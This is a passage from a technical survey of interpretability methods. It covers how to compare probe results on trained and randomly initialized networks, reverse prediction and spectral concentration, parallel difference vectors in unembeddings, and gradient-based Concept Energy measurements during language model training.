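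Claiming that training made no important difference requires an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the smallest gap between trained and untrained scores that would matter, for example 3 points. The data support equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and +3. An interval from −1 to 2 would pass, while one from −2 to 8 would be inconclusive.

Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, used this test on models that read EEG recordings of brain activity. They compared pretrained models with versions that had received some further training. With a margin of 3 points, 12 of 18 comparisons supported equivalence and the other six were unresolved. They note that the margin has no clinical justification and that fewer comparisons would have supported equivalence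 with a smaller one.

### Two properties with similar scores

The two geometric tasks in *Decodable but Not Actionable* show how much a comparison with untrained networks can change the interpretation of a probe score. The data are technical drawings written out as text, with a list of lines, circles and other elements and their numerical parameters. The probes predict two properties:

- *The local relation between two elements.* There are eight classes, such as parallel, tangent and no constraint.
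- *The global status of the drawing.* The constraints may leave some parts free to move, fix everything exactly, or be more numerous than necessary.

The text omits the constraints, so the probe must predict both properties from the geometry. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. Uniform guessing scores 0.125 on local relations and 0.333 on global status.

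In the eight pretrained models, which have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, scores are around 0.7 for local relations and slightly higher for global status. Pretraining accounts for roughly 0.2 of the score on local relations but only about 0.05 on global status. Without the untrained networks, a reader would probably conclude that the models had learned more about global status.

Further controls help explain the difference. The number of elements in a drawing alone predicts global status with a score of 0.419, and decision trees on the raw parameters reach about 0.70, slightly above the untrained networks. For local relations, the order of the elements in the list is an important cue, and shuffling it lowered the pretrained scores by 0.107 to 0.129. Even with shuffled lists, the pretrained networks scored 0.059 to 0.100 higher than untrained networks given the original order, so the order does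 not explain the whole gain.

The result for local relations also held on another collection of drawings, where pretraining added 0.118 to 0.160 for the three models tested. The experimenters could not repeat the global status test there because they had no comparable labels.

Probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725 on local relations. When asked to name the relation between the two elements in the same pairs, the models scored only between 0.028 and 0.344.

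### Reporting the gap

The raw difference between the trained and untrained scores is easy to understand, but it is hard to compare across tasks. A network that already scores 94% can gain at most 6 points. One remedy is to report the share of the remaining error that training removes:

share = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

If training raises tagging accuracy by three points, it removes half of the errors when the untrained score is 94%, but only 7.5% of them when the untrained score is 60%. *Decodable but Not Actionable* instead divides each gain by the difference between a perfect score and chance. The table compares the three measures for one of its models, Qwen2.5-3B.

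| | Local relation | Global status |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained score | 0.475 | 0.688 |
| Pretrained score | 0.694 | 0.739 |
| Raw difference | 0.220 | 0.051 |
| Difference relative to the range above chance | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Share of remaining error removed | 42% | 16% |

Pretraining matters more for local relations than for global status on every measure, but the ratio between the two gains falls from 4.3 to 2.6. Across all eight models, pretraining removes 37% to 43% of the remaining error on local relations and 13% to 16% on global status.

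The share of remaining error is calculated as if a perfect score were possible. That is doubtful for global status, because its labels come from a rule that counts constraints and can mislabel drawings with redundant constraints. If no probe could score above 0.80, for example, the most that pretraining could add to the untrained Qwen2.5-3B's score would be 0.112, and it would have achieved 46% of that. The contrast with local relations might then disappear, depending on the highest possible score for local relations.

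Garg therefore measures a probe against a floor and a ceiling:

share of headroom = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the best R² that some simple part of the input allows, and the ceiling is the best that the full input allows. Garg tested this on small transformers that estimate an effect from several simulated studies, a task for which both limits can be calculated exactly. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in R² did not show that the representation had become worse. An untrained network's score can replace the floor. For real language tasks, however, researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe's share of the gap too high.

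A report should also give an interval for the gap between trained and untrained scores across random seeds. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares a pretrained EEG model with three randomly initialized copies on seizure detection. The copies had AUROCs of 0.691, 0.696 and 0.687, and the pretrained model had 0.793. The average gap is 0.102, and a standard 95% interval based on the three scores runs from about 0.09 to 0.11.

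The randomization test would give p = 0.25 here, the smallest value possible with three untrained networks, even though the gap is more than 20 times the standard deviation of the null scores. The interval is more informative, but it assumes that the scores are roughly normal, which three values cannot confirm. It also accounts only for variation among the untrained networks. With one pretrained model, the result applies to that model, not necessarily to others that the same training could have produced.

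*Decodable but Not Actionable* resampled its test examples 1,000 times but used only one untrained network per architecture, so its intervals measure uncertainty from the choice of test examples but not from variation between random networks. For any single model, its randomization test could not give a p-value below 0.5.

The agreement among the models is better evidence. If trained and untrained networks were interchangeable, the trained network would score higher in all eight comparisons only once in 256 tries. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true because the models were given the same drawings and some belong to the same family.

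### Errors in fitting and selection

Using identical probe settings for both networks can favor one of them. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weights. If one network's hidden states are 10 times smaller, the probe needs weights 10 times larger to make the same predictions, which makes the penalty 100 times larger.

Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state determines the target perfectly and varies around zero with variance v. With n training examples, the probe's predictions are the correct values multiplied by

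nv / (nv + λ)

For n = 1,000, λ = 100 and v = 1, this factor is 0.91 and R² is 0.99. If v is 0.01 instead, the factor is 0.09 and R² is 0.17, even though the coordinate contains the same information. In the vision study by Kutluozen and colleagues, the random network's average R² rose from about 0.33 to 0.66 when cross-validation replaced a fixed penalty.

Unscaled activations cause a similar problem for probes that an optimizer trains step by step. Adam-type optimizers change each weight by about the same amount whatever the scale of the input. If one network's hidden states are 100 times smaller than another's, each step changes its probe's predictions about 100 times less, so the probe can remain underfitted when the learning rate is fixed and there are few passes through the data. Johny and Sankoorikal found gains of about 21 points in two comparisons when they used one fixed learning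 rate and 10 passes. These gains shrank when they searched 30 settings for every probe and allowed up to 500 passes.

*A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) describes a fitting procedure that avoids both errors. The experimenters standardize each coordinate using the mean and standard deviation of the training data alone. They then choose the penalty separately for each model by validation loss, from a grid covering eight or nine orders of magnitude. Trained and untrained networks may end up with different penalties, but the penalty is tuned in the same way for both.

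Mistakes in the code can be more serious than either. Johny and Sankoorikal examined a published claim that further training improved two EEG models by 36.2 and 29.5 points. For this step, the released code loaded the pretrained weights only if the user set an option that none of the supplied files set, so by default it compared a pretrained encoder with a random encoder that had received a little training. When both encoders started from pretrained weights and the probe read the encoder's output correctly, the changes were −0.6 and +0.01 points.

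The code also left dropout on while extracting one model's hidden states. This added random noise that was more than twice as large as the variation between inputs in the pretrained network's output, but only 1.1 times as large as that variation in a random network's output. Such an error can hide a real effect of training.

A control result from a single random seed can also be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives an example from outside probing, in which the control disables randomly chosen attention heads in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The control result was 36% with the original seed, but eight more seeds averaged 8%, with a maximum of 28%. On another model of the same size, the original seed was typical. The paper recommends using at least five seeds when a control shows a large or unexpected effect.

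More seeds do not help if the test set is unrepresentative. In the EEG study, the original test set contained only two patients, and an untrained encoder beat the pretrained one on them by 35.8 points. The advantage disappeared when Johny and Sankoorikal rotated the patients through five test groups. The equivalent precaution for text is to vary the documents or word types in the test set, since sentences from the same document are not independent.

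Choosing the best layer for only one network can also make the comparison unfair, and this is harder to notice. *Decodable but Not Actionable* tests eight layers and selects the one where the pretrained model does best on local relations. It then scores the untrained network at the same layer, which may not be that network's best. It doesn't select a layer this way for global status, so the choice could exaggerate the difference between local relations and global status.

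Choosing the best of several layers raises a score only slightly by chance. If all eight layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score would be about 0.014 too high on average, far less than the gains of roughly 0.2 on local relations. The error could be larger if the untrained network does best at a different depth, for example close to the embeddings, where the input is easiest to read. Plotting both networks' scores at every layer would show this. Researchers who need a single number can choose each network's best layer on validation data and score it on test data.

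## Measuring structure that probe accuracy misses

A probe's score depends only on a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, so even a carefully fitted probe doesn't reflect most of the variation between hidden states. Suppose changing a sentence from present to past tense moves the hidden state by 1 unit along one direction, while changing the topic moves it by 20 units along others. A probe could classify tense perfectly even though tense has almost no effect on where the hidden states lie.

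By the random-features theorem, a wide enough random layer can make a property readable without any training. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore measure how much of a representation the probed properties account for. They call the extreme case a linear world model. Let z be the list of factors behind an input, such as an object's shape and color, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Let f be the vector that the network computes. The network is a linear world model of these factors if

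f = Wz + μ + ε

where W is a matrix, μ is a constant vector and ε is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the factors. The average squared length of ε can be at most σ² times the variance of Wz. If σ² is close to 0, the representation is little more than a stretched and rotated copy of the factors. If σ² is large, the factors are a small part of a representation that mostly varies for other reasons.

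### Predicting the representation from the factors

An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the representation. Reverse prediction fits a linear regression in the other direction, from the factors to every number in the representation:

reverse R² = 1 − (average squared error in predicting f) / (total variance of f)

This equals the variance of Wz divided by the variance of Wz plus that of ε.

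For example, suppose an object is a square (z₁ = 1) or a circle (z₁ = −1), and red (z₂ = 1) or blue (z₂ = −1), with all four combinations equally common. A network represents each object as (z₁, z₂, c · z₁z₂). The third number is positive for red squares and blue circles and negative for the other two, so neither shape nor color alone predicts it.

| | c = 0.1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (forward) R² | 1 | 1 |
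| Variance that the factors predict | 2 | 2 |
| Total variance | 2.01 | 6 |
| Reverse R² | 0.995 | 0.33 |

A probe can read shape and color from the first two numbers in both cases, but for c = 2 the factors predict only a third of the variance.

Reverse R² has a ceiling that depends on the network. Two factors can linearly predict variation in at most two directions, so they cannot account for more variance than the two largest principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the representation varies most. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of all d principal components from largest to smallest, the ceiling for r independent factors is

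C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

For c = 2, the variances are 4, 1 and 1, so the ceiling is 5/6, and the factors reach 40% of it. For c = 0.1, the factors reach the ceiling.

Spectral concentration measures whether the factors determine the largest principal components, regardless of how much variance those components have. The experimenter keeps the top r components, rescales each to a variance of 1 and computes the reverse R² of the result. With c = 2, the largest component is the third number, which the factors do not predict, and the next is a combination of shape and color, which they predict completely. The spectral concentration is therefore 0.5. With c = 0.1, it is 1.

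The last measurement is transfer, in which the experimenter fits an ordinary probe in one condition and tests it in another, such as on images with the same contents in a different style. The probe should still work if its direction represents position in general, but it may fail if the direction depends on details of the first style.

A linear world model does well on all three measures. A low score on any of them is therefore evidence that a network is not a linear world model, but high scores do not prove that it is one.

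### A simulation in which every probe succeeds

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the measurements on synthetic data whose factors they knew exactly. They drew two numbers between −1 and 1, turned them into 256 cosines with a fixed random map, and passed the cosines through a small nonlinear network. One version of the network had random weights. They trained two others, one with weight decay and one without, to recover the two numbers with a linear output.

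The random network's forward R² rose with its width and was close to 1 at about 100 units, while its reverse R² stayed near 0.2. The table shows the results for 1,024 units.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Trained, weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Probes do equally well on the two trained networks, but weight decay raised reverse R² from 0.78 to 0.99. Kutluozen and colleagues had predicted this effect. The output layer needs large weights to read a factor from a direction with little variance. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which the network can avoid by giving the factors more variance. The amount of this structure therefore depends on regularization as well as on the task.

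The random network's reverse R² of 0.2 should be read cautiously, because it is about 80% of the ceiling set by its two largest components. Its spectral concentration is 0.71. The two factors largely determine its leading directions, but three quarters of its variance lies in hundreds of smaller ones. At this width, the random network differs from the trained ones mainly in how much other variation it contains. Spectral concentration separated them better at smaller widths. With 64 units, it was 0.31 for the random network and close to 1 for both trained ones.

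### Results on DINOv3

The main experiment used DINOv3, an image model from Meta trained without labels. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles. Every scene contains four people and two animals (a dolphin and a turtle in the underwater style, two horses in the western one). The factors are the 12 coordinates of their positions. The table compares the pretrained model with a randomly initialized copy, using the vector that summarizes the whole image.

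| Measurement | Pretrained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling reached | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Once each probe has a suitable penalty, the pretrained model's forward score is about 1.4 times the random model's, and its reverse score is about nine times the random model's. Probes alone would therefore greatly understate how much pretraining changed the representation. The factors are also easier to locate in the pretrained model. In the underwater style, its top 17 principal components contain 90% of the variance that the factors predict, compared with the top 55 to 59 in five random copies.

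But the positions account for less than a fifth of the variance in the pretrained model. The largest of three DINOv3 models had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). So a model can have a better probe score even though the probed factors explain a smaller share of its representation. This makes sense for a general-purpose model, which has to represent many things besides the factors an experimenter chose.

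In the transfer test, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a probe to one style and used it to predict positions in the other. They used averages over image patches and measured the correlation between predicted and true positions. Within a style, the correlation was 0.91 for the pretrained model and 0.51 for the random one. Across styles, it fell to 0.65 and 0.23, so the gap between the models stayed about the same. They regard this as their strongest evidence of learned structure.

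The result is weaker than it looks, because correlation is unaffected by errors of scale. Without recalibration, the predictions from the summary vector had an R² of −58.8 in the new style. After the experimenters rescaled them using half of the new images, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for random weights. Transfer also did not distinguish every trained model from its random copy. For CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, the correlation across styles was 0.34 for the trained model and 0.31 for the random copy. For ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the random copy did better, with 0.46 compared with 0.27 for the trained model.

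### When the untrained network scores higher

On some standard image datasets, the untrained network gets a better reverse prediction score than the pretrained one. The table lists the pretrained score first, then the average for five randomly initialized copies.

| Images | Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
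| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

These images show one object against a plain background, so its position, size and color account for much of the variation between pixels. On 3D Shapes, the factors predict 84% of the variance in the raw pixels, compared with 17% in the scenes with people and animals. A random network whose output stays close to its input preserves this structure. The representations of most of the random networks also vary in only a few directions, which makes a high reverse R² easier to reach. Pretraining adds other information, which can lower reverse R² while improving the probe score. On more complex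 images, photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings and the random ones 7% to 11%.

Reverse prediction therefore needs an input-only baseline as much as ordinary probes do. The need is even clearer for language than for the images. If the factors were one indicator per word type, reverse R² at the embedding layer would be exactly 1 in any untrained model with one token per word, because the word determines the vector.

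The result also depends on how the experimenter encodes the factors. The main analysis used a sine and a cosine for cyclic factors such as hue, because a color wheel has no natural starting point. With a simple numerical index instead, DINOv3's disadvantage on 3D Shapes became a small advantage. The gap had the same sign under all three encodings for only four of the six combinations of model and image dataset. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that reverse R² should not be used as a general score of model quality.

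All the measurements are linear, so a network can represent a factor faithfully along a curve and still score low. Reverse R² and spectral concentration also give little weight to factors that are rarely active or have little variance.

These results all come from vision models or the simulation, none of which used next-token training. DINOv3 learned from its own outputs, CLIP from captions, and the simulated networks from squared errors on the factors themselves. The experiments show that probe accuracy can miss large differences in structure, but they do not test whether next-token prediction creates that structure.

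Kutluozen and colleagues expect the measurements to work on language models once someone specifies the factors. Specifying them is hard for text, because no short list of factors generated it. A single concept such as gender would also account for very little of the variance in a hidden state, so its reverse R² would be low. This would not contradict the softmax theorems, which predict that the differences for a concept point the same way, not that they are large.

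### Why parallel differences are a separate test

The example with shapes and colors shows how far the two can diverge. With c = 2, going from circle to square adds (2, 0, 4) to the representation of a red object and (2, 0, −4) to that of a blue one. The cosine between these difference vectors is −0.6. If the third number instead represents the object's size, with the same variance, reverse R² from shape and color is still 0.33, but for objects of equal size, both differences are (2, 0, 0) and their cosine is 1. A low reverse R² can thus result from unrelated information that does not disrupt the concept's linear structure.

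The cosine between difference vectors is closer to what the log-odds theory predicts. Under Theorems 3 and 4 of Jiang and colleagues, training should make the unembedding differences for one concept parallel. *All or None* (2024) proves more generally that two unembedding differences are parallel within a certain subspace exactly when the log-odds of the two word pairs are proportional. An experimenter can therefore also test the prediction on the model's outputs, by checking whether the log-odds of "king" over "queen" rise and fall with those of "man" over "woman" across many contexts. Unlike the cosine, this test does not depend on how the model scales its axes.

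The usual summary of the geometric version is the average cosine over all pairs of differences:

average cosine = mean of cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over all i ≠ j

where Δᵢ is the difference vector for word pair i. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, call this the offset concentration score. They show that it can be well above zero even when the words are in the wrong pairs.

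### Shuffled pairs can look parallel too

Suppose training puts all countries in one region of the space and all capitals in another. The vector from France to Paris then points from the first region to the second, but so does the vector from France to Beijing. If the centers of the regions are 1 unit apart and each word lies 1 unit from its region's center in an unrelated direction, the expected cosine between two such vectors is about 1/3, whether the pairs are correct or shuffled. The average cosine would suggest a direction for "capital of", although nothing in the space connects France with Paris in particular.

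Fournier and colleagues control for this by keeping the first word of each pair and permuting the second. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two difference vectors from correct pairs have a higher cosine similarity than two from shuffled pairs. The score is 0.5 if the correct difference vectors are no more parallel than the shuffled ones. They measured it on 40 relations with up to 50 word pairs each, in word2vec, other word embeddings, and GPT-2's embedding matrix, which GPT-2 also uses as its unembedding.

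| Type of relation | word2vec, correct pairs | word2vec, shuffled pairs | word2vec, pairing consistency | GPT-2, correct pairs | GPT-2, pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as plurals | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 0.097 | 0.651 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 0.270 | 0.732 |
| Facts, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 0.071 | 0.513 |
| Word meaning, such as antonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 0.011 | 0.508 |

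For facts in word2vec, the shuffled pairs are almost as parallel as the correct ones. Pairs from two mismatched factual categories even had a higher average cosine (0.260) than the correct pairs. A comparison with random words, whose average cosine was 0.000, would not have revealed this problem.

GPT-2's results are more relevant because they describe the output matrix of a model trained on next-token prediction. In that matrix, grammatical relations are clearly more parallel than shuffled pairs, but for facts and word meanings there is almost no difference. These results come from one small model, and Fournier and colleagues did not measure an untrained copy.

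A model in which shuffled pairs are just as parallel as correct ones would still be consistent with Theorem 4. The theorem treats one concept at a time, and the training it describes only has to push male words one way and female words the other. In the earlier example with four random vectors, the cosine between king − queen and man − woman rose from −0.44 to 0.998. If both words in a pair move equally far, the cosine between the shuffled differences king − woman and man − queen also rises, from 0.11 to 0.99. A model with equally parallel shuffled and correct pairs would have learned to separate the two classes, but not that "king" and "queen" match in everything except gender. For correct pairs to be more parallel than shuffled ones, training also has to organize other concepts, such as royalty.

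### Comparisons with random weights so far

No published study appears to have compared parallel differences in a trained language model with those in the same model at initialization. The closest comparison with random weights is in vision, where Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, studied CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on images with known combinations of concepts. Directions within a concept had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, and directions from different concepts 0.09 to 0.12. A randomly initialized CLIP-type model also had more similar directions within concepts than across them, so that pattern alone isn't evidence of training. The random model differed in having a higher similarity across concepts, 0.32 on average.

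Another test measured how well a sum of one vector per concept reproduces each image's vector. This additive model explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the trained models and 12% to 42% in the model with random weights, depending on the image collection. The trained models did better on every collection, but comparing them with zero instead of the random model would overstate how much of this structure comes from training.

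Uselis and colleagues also offer a different theoretical reason for linear structure, which does not involve next-token prediction. They assume that linear classifiers trained on a few combinations of concepts must work, with the same probabilities, on all the others. They prove that, for binary concepts and gradient descent on a logistic loss, the representation must then be a sum of concept vectors, with perpendicular directions for different concepts.

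The nearest evidence for transformers comes from a synthetic experiment in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They trained one-layer models from scratch, with the usual cross-entropy loss, to predict the last token of facts about two groups of invented entities. Every entity in one group had a counterpart in the other with the same relations. The models first memorized the training facts, then learned to combine them, and only later identified counterparts that the training facts didn't give. By that stage, the embeddings of the two groups had become aligned, and adding one shared vector to an entity's embedding gave approximately the embedding of its counterpart.

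This shared vector is a parallel difference that arose during training, but training with the same loss did not always produce the associated ability. Models almost never acquired it when they had 64 dimensions, strong weight decay, or too few kinds of relation in their data. Minegishi and colleagues thus give an example of parallel differences developing under a softmax, and evidence that the softmax alone does not guarantee them.

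### An experiment on a language model at initialization

The missing experiment would need little compute, at least for the unembedding. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed every row of the unembedding through 32 public checkpoints of several Pythia models, using only the stored weights. They found that broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, become linearly decodable from the rows in an early period covering 0.4% to 1.1% of the training steps. They did not measure whether differences are parallel, but the same weights could be used for that. Wang and colleagues have also measured selectivity in Pythia from the first training step.

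For the unembedding, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose word pairs for each concept in which both words are single tokens and no word occurs in more than one pair.
2. Compute the average cosine for the correct pairs in the final unembedding, and for 50 random shufflings of them.
3. Do the same for the step-0 checkpoint and for 100 unembeddings redrawn from the initial distribution.
4. Subtract the shuffled average from the correct one in each network, and compare the trained difference with the untrained ones.

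The rule against repeated words matters because two differences that share a word are not independent. If Δ₁ is Mexico − Spanish and Δ₂ is Chile − Spanish, their expected cosine is 0.5 even when all three vectors are random. Without the rule, a relation in which many countries share a language would seem to have a direction before any training.

Without repeated words, the untrained unembedding behaves like random vectors, which give an average cosine of zero with a standard deviation of about 0.001 for 50 pairs in 768 dimensions. A trained average of 0.01 would be far outside this range, so the untrained unembedding is easy to beat, and the shuffled pairs are the stricter control.

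| Result | Average cosine, correct pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained unembedding | about 0 | about 0 |
| Training only separated two classes of words | above 0 | equally far above 0 |
| Training also matched the words in each pair | above 0 | lower than for correct pairs |

Shuffling also controls for word frequency. He and colleagues explain that each training step moves the correct token's row toward the hidden state and pushes all other rows away, so many rows drift in common directions. If singular nouns are more frequent than plurals, this drift could make the differences between singular and plural rows parallel, even without any concept of number. The drift would affect shuffled pairs in the same way, because they contain the same words.

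The step-0 checkpoint is useful because it shares the trained model's random seed. According to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), the relations between words in a trained embedding matrix remain correlated with those in its random starting point, however long training lasts. Pairs that were slightly parallel at step 0 might therefore still be slightly parallel after training.

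Researchers who whiten the unembedding, so that it varies equally in all directions, should estimate the whitening separately for each network. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that groups of concepts show the same perpendicular directions and regular shapes in whitened random unembeddings as in trained ones.

Hidden states are harder to test because the untrained result depends on how the experimenter builds the sentence pairs. If every pair swaps "he" for "she", the cosine between the pairs' difference vectors at that word starts at 1. If each pair swaps different words, such as "king" for "queen" and then "uncle" for "aunt", it starts near 0. The second design is the better test of a learned concept, since the network has to extract what the pairs have in common. With either design, the experimenter should compare the cosines at each layer with those from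 at least 20 untrained networks.

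## Checking whether the next-token objective produced the structure

If difference vectors are parallel after training but not at step 0, training must have produced the structure, but the softmax might not be the reason. Training also involves a body of text, the task of predicting the next token, an optimizer and settings such as weight decay. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, weight decay alone changed the geometry. To narrow down the cause, researchers can follow the loss during training, analyze a model small enough to understand completely, or change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

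### Measuring how the loss acts on a concept

Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models (410 million and one billion parameters), from step 1 to step 143,000. Five of the concepts are word statistics, such as how common a token is, four are grammatical, and three concern meaning, such as whether a name belongs to a person, an organization or a place. At every layer and checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe for each concept and measured how sensitive the next-token loss was to changes along the probe's directions.

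The measurement uses the gradient g of the loss with respect to the hidden state at one position. This vector points in the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the loss fastest. At the last layer, ignoring the final normalization, it is

g = Σⱼ p(j) · uⱼ − u(correct)

If the vocabulary contained only "king" and "queen" and "king" were correct, the gradient g of the loss with respect to the final hidden state would be p(queen) · (u(queen) − u(king)), where p is the predicted probability and u is a word's unembedding vector. Only changes to the hidden state along u(queen) − u(king) would then affect the loss. At lower layers, the gradient also depends on all the layers above.

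Let U contain k perpendicular directions of length 1, taken from the probe's weights, and let d be the size of the hidden state. The calculation has three steps:

share = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

Optimization Engagement = log₂ [share / (k/d)]

Concept Energy = Optimization Engagement (real labels) − Optimization Engagement (control labels)

The sums cover up to eight positions in each of 1,000 texts. Since k random directions capture a share of k/d on average, an engagement of 0 means the loss is no more sensitive to the probe's directions than to random ones. Each additional unit of engagement doubles the share.

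For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the gradients at two positions are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The direction (1, 0) captures 18 of the 20 units of squared length, so its share is 0.9 and its engagement is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. If the control probe's direction were (0.6, 0.8), its share would be 0.39, its engagement would be −0.37, and Concept Energy would be 1.21.

Subtracting the control probe's engagement is necessary because predicting the next token also depends on which words came before. A control probe learns directions that identify words, and the loss may be sensitive to those too. For named entities and for categories of nouns and verbs, even the control directions had positive engagement, so the real probe's engagement alone would overstate the concept's role. The subtraction also makes the result less dependent on how well the probe fits. When Wang and colleagues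 used 1/64 of the labelled data for part-of-speech probes, the real probes' peak engagement roughly tripled, while peak Concept Energy rose by 6%.

During the first 32 steps, Concept Energy was near zero. It was positive in 59% of the measurements on the larger model and 55% on the smaller one, where noise alone would give about half. From step 64 onward, it was positive in 90% and 87%, but the values were modest. For parts of speech in the smaller model, the median over those later steps was 0.38, meaning the real probe's directions captured about 1.3 times as much of the gradient as the control probe's. For the association between a token and the one two places earlier, the median was 0.11. That concept has a single probe direction, and the engagement of a single random direction in this model varies by about 0.21.

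### The order of events depends on how researchers date them

Wang and colleagues expected the loss to become sensitive to a concept before the concept became easy to decode. They dated decodability by the steepest rise in selectivity per unit of log training time, and Concept Energy by its first clear peak. They counted two events as simultaneous if their step numbers differed by a factor of less than √2. They also tried two other ways to date Concept Energy. The table shows for how many of the 12 concepts the Concept Energy event came before, at the same time as, or after the steepest rise in selectivity.

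| Date of the Concept Energy event | Pythia-410M: before / same / after | Pythia-1B: before / same / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total accumulated | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first definition tends to give an early date because it uses the earliest peak when a curve has several, and about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one. Parts of speech are a cleaner test because every layer of both models had exactly one peak and the signal was about eight times the expected noise. For this concept, Concept Energy peaked at the same time as the steepest rise in selectivity in the smaller model and after it in the larger one. The evidence that the loss acts first is therefore weaker than it appears from the counts of 11 and 9.

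A model's predictions can change later than selectivity and Concept Energy do. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, selectivity rose fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357, but the model's accuracy at choosing the right verb form rose fastest around step 1,414. The two models' predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at steps 256 and 128 and then moved away from them, but word frequency remained easy to decode for the rest of training.

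Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy is not causal evidence that the model uses a concept. Nor is it causal evidence about the softmax. The gradient describes how the loss would change if the hidden state moved. The optimizer changes weights, and Concept Energy does not measure whether those changes make a concept more linear. A model trained with another loss would also have gradients and could show the same pattern, but the study does not include one for comparison.

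Plain probe accuracy is also a problem in checkpoint studies because it can stop changing very early in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* used 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. A probe that distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed there. Probes became clearly better than chance at step 1,000 for these single-word moral distinctions, at 2,000 for positive and negative adjectives, at about 5,000 for moral distinctions that depend on several words, and at 6,000 for grammatical errors.

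To track later changes, the study added random noise to the hidden states and measured how much was needed to bring a probe's accuracy below 60%. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times larger. Scaling the noise to each layer reduced the ratio to about 2 and removed most of the apparent change after step 4,000. The measure was still useful within a layer. Fine-tuning on three collections of text gave almost the same probe accuracy (0.74 or 0.75), but repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" left 10 of the 16 layers sensitive to noise, compared with six or seven for ordinary text. The text can affect how robustly a model encodes a property even when the accuracy stays the same.

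### How a truth direction can arise from prediction

A small model can show why predicting tokens would create a linear concept. Hidden states often separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model predicts better if it tracks whether the text so far has been accurate.

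Each training example in their artificial language has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. "France, Paris, Churchill, British" is an example in words. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that knows which case applies can reduce its loss on the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

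bits. The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues first analyzed a transformer with one attention layer, equal attention to all positions so far, and a normalization that divides each hidden state by its length. Training taught the attention layer to turn a subject into its correct attribute minus the subject itself, and an attribute into its correct subject minus the attribute itself. For "France, Paris", these contributions are

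(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

so they cancel. For "France, Rome", they are

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

and nothing cancels. A false statement therefore produces a longer hidden state.

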